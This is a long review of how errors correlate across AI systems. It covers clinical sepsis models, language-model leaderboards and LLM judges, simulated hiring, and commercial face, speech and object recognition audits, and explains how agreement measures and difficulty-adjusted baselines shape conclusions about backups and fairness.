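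*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers, tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 of the university's own patients. The model's AUROC was 0.63 (0.5 is chance), substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on it.

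The fall in performance reflects a change in the definition of sepsis as well as a change of patients. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC of the sepsis model's first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external tests, so a shared model can work well in some hospitals and fail badly in others.

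Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The second version did better than the first at every site, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

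Differences between hospitals remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, whereas Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more cases. The model did worse at the two sites that were purely specialist referral centres, where patients are more complex and more of them develop sepsis after admission. Within sites, Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

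These figures exclude some patients the model could not help. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score without one. Any hospital with slow blood tests risks the same problem.

Both versions scored the same patients, so Wong and colleagues could have counted the cases that both missed. They compared overall performance instead. With each version set to catch 60% of cases, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and would be 16% if their misses were independent.

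### Regional data and training for the worst group

All four health systems had fine-tuned the new sepsis model, so the study cannot separate the benefit of local data from that of a better design. The WILDS experiments can separate them because they changed only the training data. Accuracy in the worst region for land-use classification rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, but the added images were newer as well as from the regions tested. The wheat data are clearer evidence that local data help, because the original training set included nothing from the test countries.

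Koh and colleagues did not count joint failures, but the accuracies set limits on them. Two land-use models that are each right about 32.3% of images in the same region must both fail on at least 35% of them, however different the models are. At 48.6% accuracy, that minimum falls to 3% and the maximum falls from 68% to 51%. Regional data therefore make it possible for a backup to help many more people, though how much it helps depends on how often both models still fail together.

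Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the best-known method of training for the worst group, gives more weight to existing data from whichever group the model currently serves worst. In one test, a model had to recognise abuse in online comments without being misled by mentions of groups such as Muslims or Black people. Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group from 56% to 70%, still below the 92% average under standard training.

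Group DRO did not help with geographic shifts. Compared with standard training, it lowered worst-region accuracy for land use from 32.3% to 30.8% and the wealth correlation from 0.45 to 0.39. Accuracy at the new hospital fell from 70.3% to 68.4%, which is well within the variation between runs. Group DRO probably did not help because it can protect only groups in its training data. For example, giving more weight to the hardest training hospital does not necessarily prepare a model for a different stain at another hospital.

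More recent methods are designed to account for a change in population. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained income predictors on data from 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states. Of the methods compared, its own, STABLE, kept a measure of unequal treatment closest to the intended level in those states, with accuracy at least comparable to the alternatives. Shifty, another method designed for shifting populations, lost a lot of accuracy and missed the intended level by more. STABLE is designed to control unequal treatment across groups, which is a different goal from reducing failures.

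Small improvements in worst-group scores call for caution because scores based on few examples are uncertain. In the wildlife data, some camera locations have only a handful of photographs, so *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports the average over locations with at least 50 photographs instead of the worst location's score. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines an easier remedy, which is to try many prompts for a language model and keep the one with the best worst-group score. On three benchmarks, the gain expected from chance alone was about three times as large for the worst-group score as for a comparable score on the whole test.

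More data also cannot correct every regional gap. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to train a model to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The model performed worst for Black and Hispanic people, even though they made up more than 90% of the stops and so were well represented in the data. Training separate models for the worst-served groups and locations did not reduce the gaps. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records were noisier for these groups, possibly because of biased policing. Any system trained on the same records would have the same limit.

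## Language models compared question by question

Public leaderboards test many language models on the same questions, and some publish every answer, so anyone can use the answers to build a failure matrix. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* for two leaderboards that use versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly available models, provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's leaderboard, Helm, provided answers from 71 models, including commercial ones, to 14,042 questions, each with four options.

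For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and calculated how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. On average, pairs matched 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Models that chose at random among the wrong options would match 13% of the time on Hugging Face and 33% on Helm. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on Helm exceeded the random rate.

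Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, Stanford AIMS Lab's public copy of the Helm failure matrix, lists an accuracy of 77.99% for each, so the two models missed nearly all the same questions. A customer who bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

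In the study, a typical pair of Helm models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them missed. Dividing this by 60%, the share of matching answers when both models were wrong, suggests that both were wrong on roughly 40% of those questions. For two models that each had a 30% error rate and failed independently, the figure would be 18%.

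### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used regression to find which pairs of models agree most on wrong answers. The top row of the table gives the predicted agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The other rows show how much each trait changes that figure, in percentage points.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 39.8% | 60.2% |
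| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Both one standard deviation less accurate | −0.4 | −8.3 |

On Helm, accuracy matters much more to how often models agree than whether they come from the same company. On Hugging Face, models of similar size also agreed more. The published standard errors are tiny, but the calculation seems to treat all 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent. Each model belongs to 348 of those pairs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

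Changing supplier modestly reduces the correlation between failures for newer models too. Chen tested 15 models that were current in June 2026 on a mix of four older benchmarks. The correlation averaged 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Even a larger drop in correlation may help users little. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models, using probes to classify claims as true or false based on each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes classified as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family.

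Kim and colleagues interpret the effect of accuracy as a sign that models converge as they improve. Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern. Suppose two models err independently, choose at random when they err, and take a four-option test whose key is wrong on 2% of questions. When both give the true answer to one of those questions, the leaderboard records a shared wrong answer. If each model is really right 60% of the time, their answers match in 35% of the cases where both are marked wrong, close to the 33% expected by chance. If each is really right 90% of the time, the figure is 68%, because the models make so few real errors that the faulty questions account for most of those cases.

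*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to search seven benchmarks for wrong labels. Of the 200 questions the method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabeled. Some errors had carried over unchanged from older datasets to newer ones, so two benchmarks can share the same mistake.

Wrong answers in the answer key cannot explain every error that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on numerical estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. With a correlation that high, averaging the answers of 30 models gives about as much information as averaging 1.65 independent answers (30 / (1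 + 29 × 0.591)).

In the Helm data, none of the 71 models gave the listed answer to a question about US election law. Stanford AIMS Lab displays six of their responses, and five chose the same option. This could reflect a mistake the models share or an error in the answer key, and it can be hard to tell which.

### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

The measure that Kim and colleagues use leaves out questions that only one model missed, so it cannot show how much a second model would help. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) propose chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which covers every question. CAPA extends error consistency, an older measure that counts two models as alike whenever both are wrong, even if they give different answers.

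CAPA starts with the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the average chance that two models' answers to a question would match if each chose an option at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, this chance is calculated by multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adding up the products. If only the final answers are available, c_obs is the share of questions on which the models choose the same option.

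The next step is to calculate how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. With accuracies a₁ and a₂, and k options per question, this is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same option. If the number of options varies, 1/(k − 1) becomes its average over the questions. If probabilities are available, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. Then

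CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would. Positive values, up to a maximum of 1, mean they agree more often, and negative values mean they agree less often.

Suppose two pairs of models take a four-option test. Every model is 80% accurate, so chance agreement is 65.3%. The models in one pair fail together on 10% of questions and those in the other on 4%, the rate expected if their failures were independent. In both pairs, the models choose the same wrong option on 60% of their joint failures.

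| | Joint failure on 10% | Joint failure on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70% | 64% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 6% | 2.4% |
| Observed agreement | 76% | 66.4% |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 60% |
| CAPA | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The measure used by Kim and colleagues is 60% for both pairs, but if one model backed up the other, the first pair would leave two and a half times as many questions without a right answer as the second. CAPA distinguishes the pairs, but it mixes joint failure with matching answers. The joint failure rate itself is a better guide for choosing a backup.

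### One model judging another

Developers often use one language model to grade another, and shared errors distort the grades. Kim and colleagues chose the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge, and counted another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's. The difference between the resulting score and the model's true accuracy is

P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(judge wrong, model right).

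Suppose a judge model scores another model by comparing its answers with the judge's own. The judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the other model on 60. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, the other model would score about 51. It would lose 12 points on questions where only the judge was wrong and gain about three where both gave the same wrong answer. But if both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on nine of them, the other model loses five points and gains nine, for a score of 64.

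In the leaderboard data, judges tended to overrate models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a right answer gets no credit when the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers.

Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. They also developed a way to detect some of these shared errors without an answer key, by giving both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so the models' rate of shared error is at least as high as the share of pairs for which both models do this. But if both models accept only the false claim, they do not contradict themselves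 and the test misses the error.

### A simulated job market

For a third dataset, Kim and colleagues asked 20 models from five companies to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of 0.65. Being from the same company added only 0.02 to the correlation, which was not statistically significant.

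The researchers then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, the share of applicants who got no interview would be 0.75ⁿ for n firms, or 0.3% with 20 firms. When the firms used different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview even with 20 firms. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%.

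Not all of these exclusions are errors. Twenty perfectly accurate models would all choose the same 15 of the 60 applicants, so they would also exclude 75%. The simulation shows that applying to more firms helps less when the firms' models agree, but counting the people wrongly excluded would require a separate measure of merit.

A second simulation gave each of 30 firms one job to fill, so 30 of the 60 applicants always ended up without work. When all the firms used the same model, applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they preferred, because the top-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose. But applying to more firms helped less. Someone who made 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who made one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

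The firms did worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the latest models. These models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) reached a milder conclusion about exclusion. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person, and changing the prompt produced some variety even within one model. Rejection rates may explain part of the difference between the studies, since each firm in the first simulation had to reject three quarters of its applicants. Neither study observed employers making real decisions, so their results need checking against hiring records.

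### Forecasts and scientific problems

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the model's forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74.

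The events had already happened, so the models may have seen some of the outcomes in their training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions (27%) on which all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Excluding them barely changed the average correlation, which went from 0.77 to 0.78. By the formula for averaging correlated forecasts, three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3).

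This probably overstates how alike the models are, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlate. Suppose half the questions resolve to yes, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose between 30% and 70%. Their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The résumé ratings have a similar weakness, because any mistake in a human rating affects both models' errors.

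Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research. A comparison on the same questions would be more convincing. The evidence is better for a shared bias in the average errors, which correlation ignores. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Their biases across five topics also resembled those of Metaculus forecasters before the release of ChatGPT (r = 0.87). This would make sense if the models had learned their biases from human writing, but five topics are too few to be confident (p = 0.053).

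Song, Lu and colleagues wrote 1,125 questions about research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics for *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025). GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well and badly on much the same tasks. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across tasks was above 0.8.

These correlations compare scores for whole tasks, so they don't show whether the models missed the same questions. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning chemical syntheses and 23% on working out molecules from their spectra. If other models also score lower on spectra, their scores will correlate with GPT-5's even if they miss different questions. Song and colleagues give one direct example, in which all four models made the same mistake on four of 22 questions about making a type of porous material. Even if each model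 had failed half the questions, all four would have failed the same question only about 1.4 times on average if their errors were independent. Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data and objectives are responsible, but they did not test this.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Some questions defeat nearly every model and others almost none. The baselines used by Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues do not allow for this. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from both leaderboards, with 72 models from Helm and 451 from Hugging Face, and used item response theory to build a baseline that does. Exam designers use this theory to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In the version that Jo and colleagues use, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

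Φ(aᵢθⱼ + bᵢ),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The model's ability is θⱼ. The number bᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how much ability matters. If aᵢ is 1 and bᵢ is 0, a model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of being right and a model of ability 1 has an 84% chance. On a harder question with a bᵢ of −1, their chances fall to 16% and 50%.

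The analysis has four steps:

1. Find the abilities and question parameters that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.
2. Use them to predict each model's chance of answering each question correctly.
3. Subtract this prediction from the actual result (1 for right and 0 for wrong), and then subtract the model's average difference.
4. Check whether the remaining differences, called residuals, are correlated between models.

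Jo and colleagues first gave every question the same parameters, so the baseline accounted only for the models' ability. They found strong correlation between models, as the earlier studies had. When they let difficulty vary between questions, the correlation almost disappeared in the Helm data and reversed for some pairs. Some correlation remained in the Hugging Face data.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and a typical model fails 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Two models that fit this pattern each fail 40 questions. If difficulty is ignored, the expected number of questions that both fail is 100 × 0.4² = 16. If difficulty is taken into account, the expected number is 50 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.7² = 25. The extra nine come from the variance in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 formula.

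| Baseline | Expected joint failures | Excess if both fail on 28 | Excess if both fail on 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 16 | +12 | +6 |
| Ability and difficulty | 25 | +3 | −3 |
| A separate type for each pattern of results | 28 or 22 | 0 | 0 |

If the models fail together on 22 questions, they look too similar under one baseline and unusually different under another. Using the baseline that makes them look different doesn't help a person relying on the second model, because the observed number of joint failures is the same in both rows.

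The last row illustrates a theorem by Jo and colleagues that a rich enough baseline can account for any dependence between models. With two models, every question falls into one of four types: both models succeed, only the first fails, only the second fails, or both fail. Once the type is known, each model's result is certain, so learning one gives no information about the other, and the results are independent. The same argument works for any number of models, although m models may need up to 2ᵐ types.

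Such a baseline only restates the failure matrix, and less extreme versions tend towards the same result. When Jo and colleagues allowed for several kinds of ability instead of one, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero as they added more kinds. A better statistical fit therefore doesn't show which baseline is right, so evaluators have to decide in advance which reasons for agreement to treat as normal.

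Goel and colleagues had also tested whether question difficulty explained why more capable models agree more. They measured difficulty by the share of models that answered each question correctly. Average CAPA was about the same for easy and hard questions, with a slight increase for the hardest. This result does not settle whether the overall level of agreement is higher than difficulty would predict.

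### Why similar models can look independent

Question difficulty is estimated from the models in the study, so it depends on which models are included. Suppose every model is a copy of one that fails 40 of the 100 questions. All the copies fail the same 40, so the fitted baseline treats those as almost impossible and the other 60 as trivial. It predicts 40 joint failures for each pair, which matches the number observed, so the excess is zero even though the models are identical.

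Adding other models to the comparison can reveal the similarity between two copies. If most models in the population failed 10% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, as before, the two copies would be expected to fail together on about 25 questions. They would actually fail together on 40, which is 15 more than expected.

Jo and colleagues found this problem in an experiment with similar models. The fitting procedure accounted for the models' agreement by making questions look extremely easy or extremely hard, and so missed the dependence between the models. They also prove that estimates become more stable as the models and questions become more varied. They measure variety by h, the amount of variation in the direction that varies least. For a given small error in the predicted probabilities, the upper limit on the error in the estimated abilities and difficulties is proportional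 to 1/√h, so making h four times larger halves that limit.

This is why Jo and colleagues do not conclude that the Helm models are independent. Differences in a single kind of ability describe those models well, but the models may all have been trained in similar ways, in which case the data would vary too little to reveal what they share. The Hugging Face data are more informative because, when Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters, which matched their contributors and model families better than any specialisation by subject. They therefore conclude that at least some of the correlation there reflects real similarity between related models.

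### Which question each baseline answers

Jo and colleagues use item response theory to model only whether an answer is right, so it doesn't directly test the finding that models choose the same wrong option. For that finding, the attractiveness of each option matters more than the question's overall difficulty. If one of three wrong options draws 75% of wrong answers and the others draw 12.5% each, two models that choose independently will match 59% of the time when both are wrong. That is almost the Helm average, without any special similarity between the two models.

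Tieman and Markou allow for this. For each pair of models, they use the answers of all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match. Their measure is zero if the pair shares wrong answers as often as these estimates predict.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice among wrong options (Kim and colleagues) | When two models both fail, do they match more often than guesses would? |
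| Independent models of equal accuracy (Goel and colleagues) | Do two models agree more than their accuracy would predict? |
| Product of the two error rates | How much more often do two models fail together than their error rates suggest? |
| Attraction of each wrong option (Tieman and Markou) | Do these two models share more wrong answers than other models do? |
| Ability and item difficulty (Jo and colleagues) | Do models fail together more than we would expect from how hard the questions are for this population? |

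The product of the error rates remains the most useful baseline for a user who wants a backup. Adjusting for difficulty is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether two models share a particular weakness, but it can hide a weakness that all the models share. If the 50 hard questions in the earlier example were all about one country's law, adjusting for their difficulty could leave no excess of shared errors, although both models would fail on about half of them.

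An evaluator can only notice failures that cluster by country if the data show which country each question concerns. The failure matrix from Stanford AIMS Lab includes each question, the listed answer and the models' responses, but no label for language or region. Some questions still depend on place, such as one that asks which of two actions is morally wrong by ordinary US standards in 2020.

The Colombian benchmark is an exception because all its questions concern Colombian law. Manrique and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The benchmark has no matching questions about another country's law, so these figures cannot show whether the models serve Colombian users worse than users elsewhere.

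## Audits of commercial face, speech and image systems

Companies that sell face, speech and image recognition seldom publish their systems' answers, so outside researchers test the products themselves. They send the same photographs or recordings to several vendors and compare the results. These audits test the products as customers get them, but rarely show why a system fails, because vendors disclose little about their training data. The best-known audits date from 2018 to 2020 and describe products that have since changed. They found that several vendors' products all made more errors for the same groups of people, but did not measure how often the products made errors for the same person.

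### Parallel gaps between groups

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products that classify a face as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. About 80% and 86% of the people in the two existing test sets they examined had lighter skin, so they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru divided into a lighter and a darker half. The table gives the error rates from April and May 2017.

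| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the photographs but at least 61% of each product's errors. Microsoft and IBM made the fewest errors on lighter-skinned men, while Face++ made the fewest on darker-skinned men.

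Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African photographs alone to check whether photo quality explained the gap. These photographs were the most consistent and showed people with a wide range of skin types, while those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%, and all of Microsoft's errors involved darker-skinned women. Skin tone may not be the direct cause, however. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may correlate with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

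Similar gaps across systems can occur even if the systems misclassify different people. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women. If the three products' errors were independent within that group, all three would misclassify about seven of them, but the error rates alone are compatible with any number from zero to 56.

The gaps between groups make joint failure more common across the whole population. If the products' errors were independent within each of the four groups, all three products would fail on 0.53% of the parliamentarians, seven times the 0.076% expected if errors were independent across the whole population. Nearly all of those people would be darker-skinned women.

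### Speech recognition

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) compared speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 short clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser substitutes, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

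The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and every product's rate was nearly twice as high for Black speakers. Microsoft's recogniser was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. A Black speaker who switched from Apple's recogniser to Microsoft's could therefore expect far fewer errors, but still more than a white speaker using Apple's.

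Koenecke and colleagues also averaged the five products' error rates for each clip. This average exceeded 50% for 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers. These figures come closer to measuring joint failure, because a single bad product would seldom raise the average that far. They still don't show that all five products failed on these clips, since the average would be 52% if four products had error rates of 65% and the fifth made no errors.

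Koenecke and colleagues' analysis suggests that the gap in error rates comes from how the systems process sound. The recognisers' vocabularies included between 98% and 99% of the words each group used. The study used publicly available language models as a stand-in for the vendors' own, and these predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better than the white speakers'. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

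Among Black speakers, the median error rate was 38% in Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina, but only 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites where the white speakers lived. The Rochester clips also contained the fewest features of African American Vernacular English. Only 13 speakers came from Rochester, so the difference may not hold for the city as a whole, but it suggests that dialect predicts these products' errors better than race does.

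The Black and white speakers' recordings came from different research projects, so differences in audio quality could also have contributed to the gap. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* by using a single collection of recordings from Washington State. They compared the word error rates of four products for four ethnic groups, including the Yakama, a Native American people. They tested the products in 2022, but the paper did not appear until October 2025.

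| | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| ChicanX (Mexican American) | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |

In Scott and colleagues' figures, every product did at least as well for white speakers as for any other group, but the worst-served group varied. Google's product did worst for African American speakers, Amazon's and IBM's did worst for ChicanX speakers, and Apple's did equally badly for three groups. IBM's had no gap between Black and white speakers. The gaps were therefore less consistent across systems than Scott and colleagues describe, and a speaker from one of the worse-served groups might gain a lot by choosing the right product.

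Each group also had only four speakers, who read words from a list, so one unusual voice could change a group's average considerably. Scott and colleagues attribute much of the disparity to differences in vowels, which can lead a recogniser to transcribe "caught" as "cot". But the three speech features they published counts for coincided with at most 13 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's product made for African American speakers.

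When a speech recogniser keeps failing, many users change how they speak. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. Most said they constantly had to adjust to make voice technology work. They switched dialect, exaggerated their pronunciation or repeated themselves, and they often blamed themselves even though they knew the technology had not been designed for them. Error rates don't measure this effort, and they can understate the problem if people change their speech before the test.

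### Household objects

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems that name the objects in a photograph. Five were commercial products from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and the sixth was a research model trained on public data. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection that shows everyday items in 264 homes across 54 countries and records each household's income. Human judges counted a system as right if any of its five best guesses matched the object.

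All six systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. Average accuracy was about 15 points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

In one published example, all six systems failed to identify soap photographed in a Nepalese home, and all included "food" among their guesses. This shows that systems from different vendors can make the same mistake, but not how often they do.

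DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes that would affect many developers at once. Three widely used image datasets contained few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. Developers had also usually built such datasets by searching for English words. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns pictures that look different from the English results, so a system trained only on the English results will have had few pictures of Indian weddings in its training data.

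Some of the gap may come from the test itself. All the judges lived in the United States. Dollar Street also sometimes labels objects by their purpose, so a "refrigerator" in a poor household may be a pot used to keep food cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) addresses this labeling problem by describing what each object is for. It covers 38,479 Dollar Street photographs from 63 countries, and in a check by 21 people from seven countries, the descriptions matched the photographs more than 85% of the time.

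*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) cites research in which CLIP, a newer general-purpose image model, also became less accurate as household income fell.

### Face recognition and the developer's region

Gender classification is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people often cite audits of gender classification as evidence about face recognition. Their study, for the US standards institute NIST, tested 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

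A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Operators normally use one threshold for everyone, so if an algorithm tends to give higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, it will produce more false positives for that group.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On high-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits, most algorithms had the highest false positive rates for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

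A number of algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. This is good evidence that East Asian faces are not inherently harder to tell apart, because these algorithms processed the same photographs as the others. The more likely explanation is that developers in China trained on more East Asian faces.

*An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, published in 2011, combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict thresholds that most security applications need, the Western combination recognized white faces more accurately than East Asian faces, and the East Asian combination did the reverse.

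Neither study changed the training data and measured the effect, so the evidence that training region causes the differences is indirect. Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, and they treat a developer's location only as a proxy for whose faces were in its training data. Developers in different countries may also use different methods. A regional advantage also does not always carry over to other tasks. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ partly to see whether a Chinese product would show a different pattern, and it too did worst on darker-skinned women.

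If training region is the cause, a customer could reduce joint failures by combining algorithms from different regions. Suppose one algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of East Asian strangers and 1 in 100,000 pairs of Eastern European strangers, and another has the opposite rates. If a door opens only when both report a match, and their errors are independent within each group, an impostor from either group would succeed once in 100 million attempts. With two algorithms of the first kind, the rate for East Asian impostors would be one in a million. Employees would be locked out more often, however, because they would also need a match from both algorithms.

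NIST's *FRTE Demographics* is a continuing comparison of face recognition algorithms, whose main tables were last updated on 5 March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a match. It then reports the lowest and highest false positive rates among 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. NIST now names under-representation in training data as one possible cause of the differences in false positives, which occur even in excellent photographs. False negatives depend much more on photo quality, such as whether the lighting suits a person's skin tone. Better cameras should therefore help with false negatives but will not remove the differences in false positives.

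The differences can be extreme when several traits combine. Verihubs, an identity verification vendor, cites an example from a 2022 NIST report. At a threshold where Polish men aged 35 to 50 had a false positive rate of 1 in 25,000, Nigerian women aged 65 and over had a rate of about 1 in 35, roughly 700 times as high.

False positives are more likely in a database search than in a single comparison. Suppose a database contains 100 people of the same sex, age range and region as the person in a photograph, but not that person. If the comparisons are independent, a false positive rate of 1 in 25,000 per comparison gives a 0.4% chance of at least one false positive, and a rate of 1 in 35 gives a 94% chance. NIST notes that some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so this calculation does not apply to them.

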